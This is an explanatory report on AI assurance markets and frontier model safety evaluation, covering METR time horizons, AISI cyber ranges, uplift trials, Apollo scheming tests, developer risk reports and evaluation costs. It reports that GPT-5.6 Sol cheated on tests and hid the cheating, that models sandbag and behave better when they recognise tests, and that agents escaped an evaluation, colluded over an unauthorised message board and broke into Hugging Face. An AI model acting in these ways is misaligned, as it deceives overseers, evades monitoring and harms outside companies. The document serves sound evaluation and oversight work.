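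The price also depends on who demands the result. A vendor that could win a £2 million contract from a bank will readily pay £50,000 for the certificate the bank requires. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that such demands are becoming more common, with investors asking for assurance evidence before they invest, insurers considering it when deciding what to cover, and procurement teams beginning to write AI governance into contracts. But the paper gives no figures, and techUK represents technology companies, some of which sell assurance.

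When a law requires an audit, the buyer wants a valid one at the lowest price. New York City fines employers that use a hiring tool without the required bias audit $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that ignored the law for 30 days could owe about $44,000 for one tool. An employer would find it hard to justify paying much more than the likely fines for an audit on legal grounds alone, particularly if it doubted that anyone would check.

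DSIT found that most British users of assurance wanted to protect their reputation, and that they might not realise how assurance could help with other risks. Only 44 per cent of the business leaders it surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing rules. This suggests that there are many potential customers, though some may not know what to ask for.

### Who sells assurance

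Large accounting and consulting firms already have clients who trust them to check accounts or advise on risk. They can add AI to this work and hire or buy the technical skills they lack. Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy specialising in biological risks, in 2024. Accenture owns Faculty, the AI company whose staff will work inside Anthropic. DSIT cites research by a group of British regulators which found that larger providers tend to offer audits of a system's whole life, with tailored recommendations, while smaller providers more often check governance from a distance.

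Most specialist suppliers are small. About 60 per cent of all the suppliers DSIT counted were small or medium-sized businesses, and between 47 and 69 per cent were in London. The Social Market Foundation names Mindgard, Advai, Holistic AI and Aligned AI among the British start-ups. *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*, written for DSIT by the consultancy Perspective Economics, identified 66 UK firms that sell security for AI systems, only 14 of them specialists. The median headcount was 16.

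Security companies have bought several start-ups that test and protect AI systems. In September 2025 F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, which attacks its customers' AI systems to find weaknesses and then blocks similar attacks. Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera the same month without giving a price, but press reports put it at about $300 million. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI earlier that year for a reported $650 million to $700 million. These two reported prices are less certain than the one F5 announced.

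These deals show that large companies expect to make money from AI security. They are weaker evidence of demand for testing alone, because each of the three start-ups also sold software that protects AI systems in use. Customers pay for such software every month but buy tests one at a time. Tests sold with the software are also likely to concentrate on faults that it can fix.

Investors are also funding benchmark companies. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC (2026) that the company had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 that year. The funding reflects what investors hope the company will earn, so it provides little evidence of what customers already pay.

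### Why suppliers struggle to grow

The British government names four obstacles in its roadmap: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. On quality, it found that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. Standards for AI systems and for the people who check them were also incomplete. Customers who can't judge the quality of competing firms may choose on price.

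Firms also struggle to find staff. An auditor may need to understand machine learning, law, standards and the client's industry, and no established course teaches all of these. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found in a study for the government that AI auditors need to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use, assurance firms train auditors themselves. Smaller firms find it particularly hard to attract and keep staff.

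Even a skilled auditor needs information from the client. Some services require only documents about how a system is managed, while others require the training data, the model's parameters, its outputs or the record of changes since launch. Clients may refuse because the information is commercially sensitive or because they put delivery deadlines first. They may also hand over too much and create a security risk, and some have never kept the necessary records. One technical remedy is a secure computing environment in which an outsider can run tests without either side exposing its secrets. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one.

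The government judged that market incentives to invest in new testing methods were weak. It promised an £11 million fund for tools that address risks from highly capable AI. An earlier competition had awarded just over £500,000 to four teams developing ways to audit systems for bias. The new fund equals about 1 per cent of the market's estimated annual GVA, so it can pay for some new methods but can't do much by itself to enlarge the market.

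### Why the government chose people over firms

To improve quality, the government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods that firms use, or accrediting the firms themselves. In the roadmap, it chose to begin with individuals and concluded that the market was too young to benefit fully from the other two options.

Accrediting assurance firms would require a common definition of competence. But one firm may interview managers about governance while another attacks a chatbot, and a requirement general enough to fit both would be a weak test of either. There were also few standards to assess firms against. The government thought accredited certification of management systems was the most practical option for the near future, and UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Such accreditation would not show that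 a red-teaming firm is good at finding faults.

Certifying methods had other drawbacks. Assurance firms often combine methods to suit a client, so they might need several certificates for a single job. A certificate could also give the impression that experts agree on the best way to test a system when they don't, and it could discourage a firm from improving a method that had already passed. The government pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Many companies decided against it because of the cost, and approval took six months to a year on average, in which time an AI developer may release several models.

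Individuals seemed a better starting point because related professions, such as cybersecurity and internal audit, already have qualifications to build on. Still, the government thought it premature to set up a regulated profession immediately, so it decided to form a consortium to do the preparatory work first.

### The consortium by late 2026

The AI Assurance Consortium had started work by June 2026, nine months after the roadmap appeared. BCS chairs it, and techUK leads a group that represents companies building, buying and using AI. In its first year, the consortium is supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills different assurance jobs require, and map the information assurance firms need from clients. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* also mentions a registration process among the consortium's plans. According to techUK, auditors will probably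 be the first to get a professional certificate, because auditing is the most mature part of the market.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains Britain's measurement standards, leads a new Centre for AI Measurement. The centre is meant to deliver the aims of the £11 million fund by strengthening the science behind AI testing and helping reliable tools reach the market sooner, according to *One year on*, techUK's notice of a meeting held on 28 September 2026 to review progress.

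The consortium does not appear to have published a finished code, skills framework or information guide by early October 2026. Its first year runs into 2027, so these are not overdue. But a British bank choosing an assurance firm now has no professional register to check, and must rely on references, the firm's reputation and its own reading of a sample report.

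## What does a long-range safety evaluation of a frontier model involve?

Researchers who evaluate frontier models measure how long a task a model can complete without help and test it for dangerous abilities such as hacking. They also look for signs that it deceives people and review developers' arguments that their models are safe, but none of this work leads to a certificate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

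To measure a time horizon, METR needs tasks it can rank by difficulty. METR (2026) expanded its collection in January to 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled person minutes or less, and 31 take eight hours or more. Each has a clear goal that software can check.

To measure how long a task takes people, METR first hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

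METR relies on experts' estimates for tasks where it has no reliable times. The longest tasks matter most for the strongest models, but in January METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest.

Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. After fixing faults on a small practice set, it has the model attempt each task six times. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

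METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the probability *P* that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* hours:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model should complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. METR's software finds the values of *h* and *b* that best match the model's successes and failures.

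The curve doesn't show how much results vary among tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on an older set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A model's measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR replaced its old set of 170 tasks with the new one. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction cut some of them by 20 per cent and changed older models' results less. The best models now complete so many of the tasks that a few hard ones largely determine the score, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

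### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the final model, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers).

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

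| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30 per cent and the horizon is probably below 20 hours. If the evaluator counts cheating as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is above 20 hours. If the evaluator excludes the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50 per cent, but based on only six attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several long tasks.

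The lowest figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut, while the highest figure counts work it never did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the usual method puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores from OpenAI, the model's developer, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

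### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They need little background knowledge, involve no colleagues or customers, and have answers that a computer can mark. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate what models can do in real research. He compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He writes that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. These figures are also biased, because both companies chose what data to release and their staff choose which tasks to give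 to AI. But they describe actual work, and are a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can replace a researcher for a day and a half.

The objection is weaker for some dangerous uses. A hacker can tell immediately whether an attack has worked, much as METR's software can, and a model can retry many times.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are closer to real research, but METR needs people to mark them, and those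 people may disagree.

### Can the model break into a network?

A time horizon is an average over many skills, so evaluators build separate tests to find out whether a model could cause a specific kind of harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its hacking tasks into four levels, from those a technical non-expert could do to those that need an expert, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI also tests models on simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers.

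A model that can do each part of an attack may still fail to carry out the whole attack. If an attack had 32 steps and a model had a 95 per cent chance of completing each one, it would complete the whole sequence only about 19 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would be about 72 per cent. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so evaluators have to test the full sequence.

AISI does this on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where people or AI agents can practise attacks safely. Its range The Last Ones imitates a company's network. The full attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. The AI agent works alone with a fixed budget of computing power, and AISI records how many steps it completes.

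In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. Even 7 per cent is high for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The test range is also easier to attack than many real networks, because it has no security staff responding and the agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network once it had a way in. It is much weaker evidence that the model could do the same to a bank with a security team watching around the clock.

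### Can the model help a novice in a laboratory?

For biological weapons, evaluators mainly want to know whether a model gives people abilities they would otherwise lack. Models do well on written biology questions, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices with laboratory work in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

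Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The investigators did not know who was in which group.

About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The gap was widest for growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but even this difference was not quite statistically significant. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from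 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial could have missed a sizeable effect because only nine people completed the sequence, four with AI and five without. Researchers would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 per cent. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, such as AI enabling most novices to finish the sequence.

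By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released more capable models. Developers release new models several times a year, and repeating the trial for each one would take a laboratory, many volunteers and months of work. Evaluators therefore often use written tests instead, even though this trial found a gap between how well models do on such tests and how much they help in practice.

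### Testing for deception and sabotage

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models before release, studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. In a typical test, evaluators give a model a task, some tools and a reason to misbehave. For example, the model might be managing a company's files and read in a memo that its replacement will pursue a different goal. Evaluators record whether it switches off monitoring, copies itself elsewhere or alters data, and then question it to see whether it admits what it did.

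Evaluators test a model's ability and willingness to sabotage work. To test ability, they tell the model to sabotage a piece of work and see whether it can do so unnoticed. To test willingness, they leave sabotage as an option and see whether the model chooses it. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, scored almost perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and did better than people, though this did not mean it would sabotage research unprompted.

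Apollo also checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model might do this to make its abilities look less dangerous. In 2025, Apollo found evidence of sandbagging in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In July 2026, Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with earlier versions of the same model. It found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. Because this conclusion is relative, it is reassuring only if the older models were safe enough. Risk could also build up through a series of increases, each too small to fail such a comparison.

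Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Suppose a model would sabotage 5 per cent of real jobs, but it recognises 80 per cent of tests and never commits sabotage in those. Evaluators would see sabotage in only 1 per cent of their tests, and in none if the model recognised every test.

Apollo found that Muse Spark, a Meta model released in April 2026, recognised tests more often than any model it had studied before. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card for that model, Apollo saw no new serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model so often said it was being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much without many more experiments.

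Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic and read the chain of thought for signs that the model suspects it is being tested. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and developers can accidentally make the problem worse through training. In a July 2026 paper, Apollo reported that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models, which rewards good results, makes a model more inclined to do whatever it thinks the grader wants. Such a model could score well on safety tests without being safer elsewhere.

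METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and its attempts to hide the cheating. METR thought this meant the company would probably also notice worse behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection.

This argument makes test results hard to interpret, since both bad and good behaviour can be a warning sign. Evaluators can partly resolve this by finding out how the developer trained the model. If the developer never penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, the model had less reason to learn to hide its intentions there. METR considers the matter impossible to settle with an ordinary pre-release test, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

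### Reviewing a developer's own argument

Developers increasingly write documents arguing that their models do not pose a severe risk. An outside reviewer can read the full document and its supporting evidence and judge whether the conclusion follows. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's claim that two Claude models carried a "very low" but not negligible risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts that included material it later removed from the public version.

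METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly. METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated AI research, which addressed the risk that AI could speed up its own development so much that safety work cannot keep pace. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was small and its questions were too coarse, and earlier research by METR had shown that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied heavily on evidence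 the public cannot see.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next report, from August 2026, in different depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research, METR also spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

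Anthropic's models have improved an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had previously risen by 10 points a year, they would now be rising by about 19. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute. Staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR's criticism of the earlier survey is a reason to treat it with caution.

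METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So METR and Anthropic could disagree about a threshold Anthropic had written, even though they had much of the same evidence.

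Readers can't easily decide who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Looking across four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. This is broader than a review of one company's report, which can't show how the whole industry is doing. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and asked how staff used and monitored them. The report covers 16 February to 16 March.

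The main conclusion, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR did not report that any agents had done this. Customers could not have reached this conclusion by testing released products, because it concerns models and working practices inside the companies. In separate exercises, according to METR's *Updates*, METR testers spent three weeks at each of Anthropic and OpenAI testing the systems that monitor internal agents, and found new weaknesses in both. A tester from Redwood Research joined them at OpenAI.

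### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research investigated and published their reports on 26 August. With an incident like this, investigators can start from real harm instead of an invented scenario. As in an air accident inquiry, they reconstruct the sequence of events, using the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning, and try to establish why the agents acted as they did.

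METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

METR had defined cheating in its own tests as exploiting the test instead of solving the task. In the Hugging Face incident, similar behaviour harmed an outside company. An evaluator who tested one agent at a time would also have missed how hundreds of them worked together. But the incident was a single case and not a designed experiment, so it is hard to tell how often agents would behave this way or which safeguard would have stopped them.

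### How much confidence does each kind of work give?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors have more access and can rule out more kinds of error or deception. The proposal includes estimates of when each level would be practical.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Already |
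| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; partial access to how systems work, internal records, interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, inspections and checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

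At AAL-1, the auditor mostly trusts what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and check that the tested model is the one customers use. AAL-4 is meant for situations as demanding as verifying an agreement between the United States and China when each side suspects the other of cheating. The dates for the two highest levels assume large investments starting soon after the paper was published.

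The scale is designed for audits of a whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one model can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company, because the company may have a riskier model that only its staff can use. Anthropic had such internal models in 2026. An auditor can also check a model's safeguards carefully but miss weak security that would let someone steal the model and run it without those safeguards.

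In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and Apollo's tests are still at that level, as is AISI's cyber range if it counts as part of an audit. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic came closer to AAL-2, because METR's staff saw internal data and interviewed employees. But they concentrated on the speed of AI research, and a full AAL-2 audit would also examine areas such as security, safeguards and release decisions. No public evaluation described here comes close to AAL-3.

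### Comparison with commercial assurance

| | Commercial assurance | Long-range safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One product, one use or one company's procedures | A frontier model, and sometimes the developer's internal use of it |
| Access | Company records, interviews and the finished product | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards, chains of thought and sometimes internal research data |
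| Duration | Days or weeks, often with yearly or quarterly checks | One or two weeks for a set of task runs; months for a laboratory trial or a deep assessment |
| Standard | A published standard, a law or the client's requirements | The developer's own thresholds, comparison with older models, or questions the evaluator chooses |
| Reader | Customers, purchasing staff and regulators | The developer's managers, governments, researchers and the public, sometimes in redacted form |
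| What a pass means | The product or procedures met stated requirements at the time | Evaluators found no sign of a particular danger with the methods and access they had |

A company can sell an ISO/IEC 42001 audit as a fixed product because buyer and seller know beforehand what the auditor will check and what counts as a pass. There is no comparable agreement about how capable a frontier model may be before it is too dangerous to release. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own thresholds, and the dispute over Anthropic's early warning threshold shows how hard such thresholds are to apply. METR is still developing its approach too. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR sets out the evidence it wants about a developer's incidents, control over internal agents and pace of research, and asks developers to help produce it.

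The tests also become outdated quickly. METR more than doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, found by May that they were too easy to measure the best models, and added much longer ones in November. A test sold unchanged for three years, the usual life of an ISO certificate, would be useless by the end of the first year. Evaluators also have to keep many tasks secret, as Vals AI does with its benchmarks, which makes it harder for buyers to inspect what they are paying for.

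A seller could still offer parts of the work at a set price, such as running a model through a fixed collection of hacking tasks. The buyer would get a score, but someone would then have to decide whether the model had cheated, whether it had recognised the test, and whether a real attacker could do better. Financial auditors sell work that also relies on judgement, but they have agreed accounting rules and decades of past failures to learn from, and they check accounts for a year that has already ended. An evaluator of a frontier model has to predict what the model will do after release, when millions of people can give it new tools and instructions.

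## What does frontier evaluation cost, and who funds it?

Most of the cost of evaluating a frontier model is pay for researchers whom AI developers also want to hire. Evaluators rarely publish what a single evaluation costs, but job advertisements, price lists and public contracts contain enough figures for a rough estimate.

### Researchers and the people who time tasks

METR advertises a research job, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, at a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with much higher pay possible for exceptional researchers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites other vacancies at up to $503,000. METR also pays for health insurance, lunch and dinner, and pension contributions of up to 8 per cent of salary. If these benefits, payroll taxes and office space add 30 per cent to salary, a researcher on $350,000 costs METR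 about $455,000 a year, or $8,750 a week.

At that rate, the three weeks one METR employee spent testing Anthropic's agent monitoring cost about $26,000 in staff time. The two-person test at OpenAI probably cost about twice as much.

METR can't save much by hiring less experienced people. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they trained a model. To judge these arguments, METR needs people who follow the latest safety research closely, and developers compete to hire the same people.

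Human baselines, which measure how long skilled people take on each task, are a smaller expense. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement that appears to date from the winter of 2024–25, offers $100 an hour plus two bonuses based on a task's average completion time. Everyone who completes the task gets another $50 for each hour of that average, and the fastest person gets a further $100 for each hour of it.

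If three people each complete a task in about eight hours, METR pays them $4,400 in total: $2,400 in basic pay, $1,200 in bonuses for finishing and $800 for the fastest time. If half of those who try the task fail, METR needs six attempts to get three usable times, and the cost rises to $6,800.

Timing specialists on the 26 long tasks for which METR had only estimated completion times in January 2026 would cost about $265,000 if the tasks took 12 hours on average and half the attempts failed. That is about 2 per cent of the donations METR received in 2024, so cost alone doesn't explain why it relied on estimates. METR would also have to find specialists willing to make 156 timed attempts, each requiring about a day and a half of work.

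Human baselines get more expensive as models improve. Three successful attempts at a task that takes a person a month, or 160 hours, would cost $88,000 at the same rates. Few good engineers can spend a month on one task, and METR would need many such tasks to measure a model that can do a month's work.

### Model usage

Developers charge for model usage by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, so short tests are cheap. In 2025, researchers led by a Princeton group ran 21,730 attempts for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on nine benchmarks. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each on average.

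Frontier models cost more to run on longer tasks, but still much less than human work. Redwood Research estimates that, on tasks the models complete half the time, they cost roughly 3 per cent of what people would charge. At that rate, a model would use about $36 of computing on a task that takes a $100-an-hour engineer 12 hours. Redwood also found that this percentage had not risen as models improved, and that the cost per task grows because the tasks get longer.

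Some security tests use far more tokens. When Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated company network, it allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's list price was $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. An attempt that used all 100 million would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, and ten would cost between $25,000 and $125,000. The lower end is more realistic because agents read far more than they write, and discounts for text the model has already processed can reduce the bill further.

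### Keeping unreleased models secret

An evaluator with access to an unreleased model also has to protect it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. This slows the work because colleagues outside the project can't help with problems the team isn't allowed to describe.

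Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. Attackers later searched METR's public systems systematically for weaknesses. METR investigated with its security consultants and believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. It has not published what the investigation or its regular security work costs, so any estimate of what security adds to the cost of an evaluation is largely a guess.

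### A rough costing

The table below estimates the cost of two versions of a pre-release evaluation that measures a model's time horizon and tests the model on a cyber range. The smaller version resembles what evaluators already do in a few weeks. In the larger version, a team adds new tasks and spends 11 weeks on the model, as long as METR spent on its study of AI research at Anthropic in 2026.

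| Item | Smaller evaluation | Larger evaluation | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $140,000 | $770,000 | Four people for 4 weeks, or eight people for 11 weeks, at $8,750 a week each |
| Human baselines | $0 | $66,000 | Existing times, or ten new 12-hour tasks with three successful attempts each |
| Model usage | $37,000 | $137,000 | 228 tasks, six attempts each, at $9 an attempt; ten cyber range attempts at $2,500 or $12,500 |
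| Security | $14,000 | $77,000 | 10 per cent of staff cost |
| Total | $191,000 | $1,050,000 | |

The figure of $9 per attempt is based on the assumptions that the average task takes a person three hours at $100 an hour and that the model costs 3 per cent as much as the person. The table excludes the cost of designing the tasks and building the software that runs them, which an evaluator can spread over many models.

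Staff costs make up almost three-quarters of the total in both versions. If they were 50% higher, the total would rise by more than a third, whereas a 50% increase in model usage costs would raise it by less than a tenth. An evaluator like METR would probably pay less than the total in the table because developers give it free use of their models.

A laboratory trial in biology could cost more than everything in the table. The cost of Hong and colleagues' trial does not appear to be public. If each of its 153 participants cost $7,500 in pay, materials, laboratory space and supervision, the total would be about $1.15 million. At the same rate, a trial with 300 people in each group, roughly the size needed to detect a doubling of the success rate, would cost $4.5 million. The $7,500 is an assumption, but at half that figure the larger trial would still cost over $2 million.

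### What governments pay

The clearest public price comes from the European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. In 2025, it offered €9.08 million for technical help with AI safety, divided into six contracts. Five cover different kinds of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covers software for testing agents. The contracts average about €1.5 million, which would pay for several evaluations at the costs in the table. But the contractors must also develop methods and model how harm could occur, so this isn't the price of testing one model.

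METR has a contract to help the AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control, and says the contract provides a small part of its income. The office is likely to need more such help. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, said the office was due to become the first regulator with binding powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026.

Britain spends the most on its own evaluators. AISI has advertised annual funding of £66 million (nearly $90 million) and more than 100 technical staff. It has advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range is below the lowest salary in METR's advertisement for researchers, although London salaries are generally lower than California's. Besides pay, AISI can offer work with the intelligence services and early access to several developers' models.

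The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a much smaller staff and budget. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 budget. At METR's estimated costs, that would employ about 22 researchers and leave nothing for computing or security. Government salaries are lower, so the same money would employ more people, but the lower pay makes it harder to recruit those who have offers from OpenAI or Anthropic.

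### How METR pays for its work

METR gets most of its funding from donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In all of 2024, it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to CNBC, citing METR's latest tax filing.

These two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years and the tax filing covers only one. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced about $17 million for METR's share of Canary, a $38 million project with the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. The $17 million is more than all the contributions METR recorded for the year, so part of it must have counted towards other years.

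METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff when CNBC reported on it in October. Employing 50 researchers at $455,000 each would cost about $23 million a year, so $71 million would last roughly three years. This estimate is rough because METR plans to spend some of the money on other things, and support staff may earn less than researchers. Still, METR appears to have enough to grow, but not to become several times larger without raising more.

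METR's donors include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, Packard and Pew, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds. AISI also supports it. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and from anyone giving at their direction. Its policy was looser at the time of an earlier fundraising post by Barnes, when it was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and together supplied less than half of its funding.

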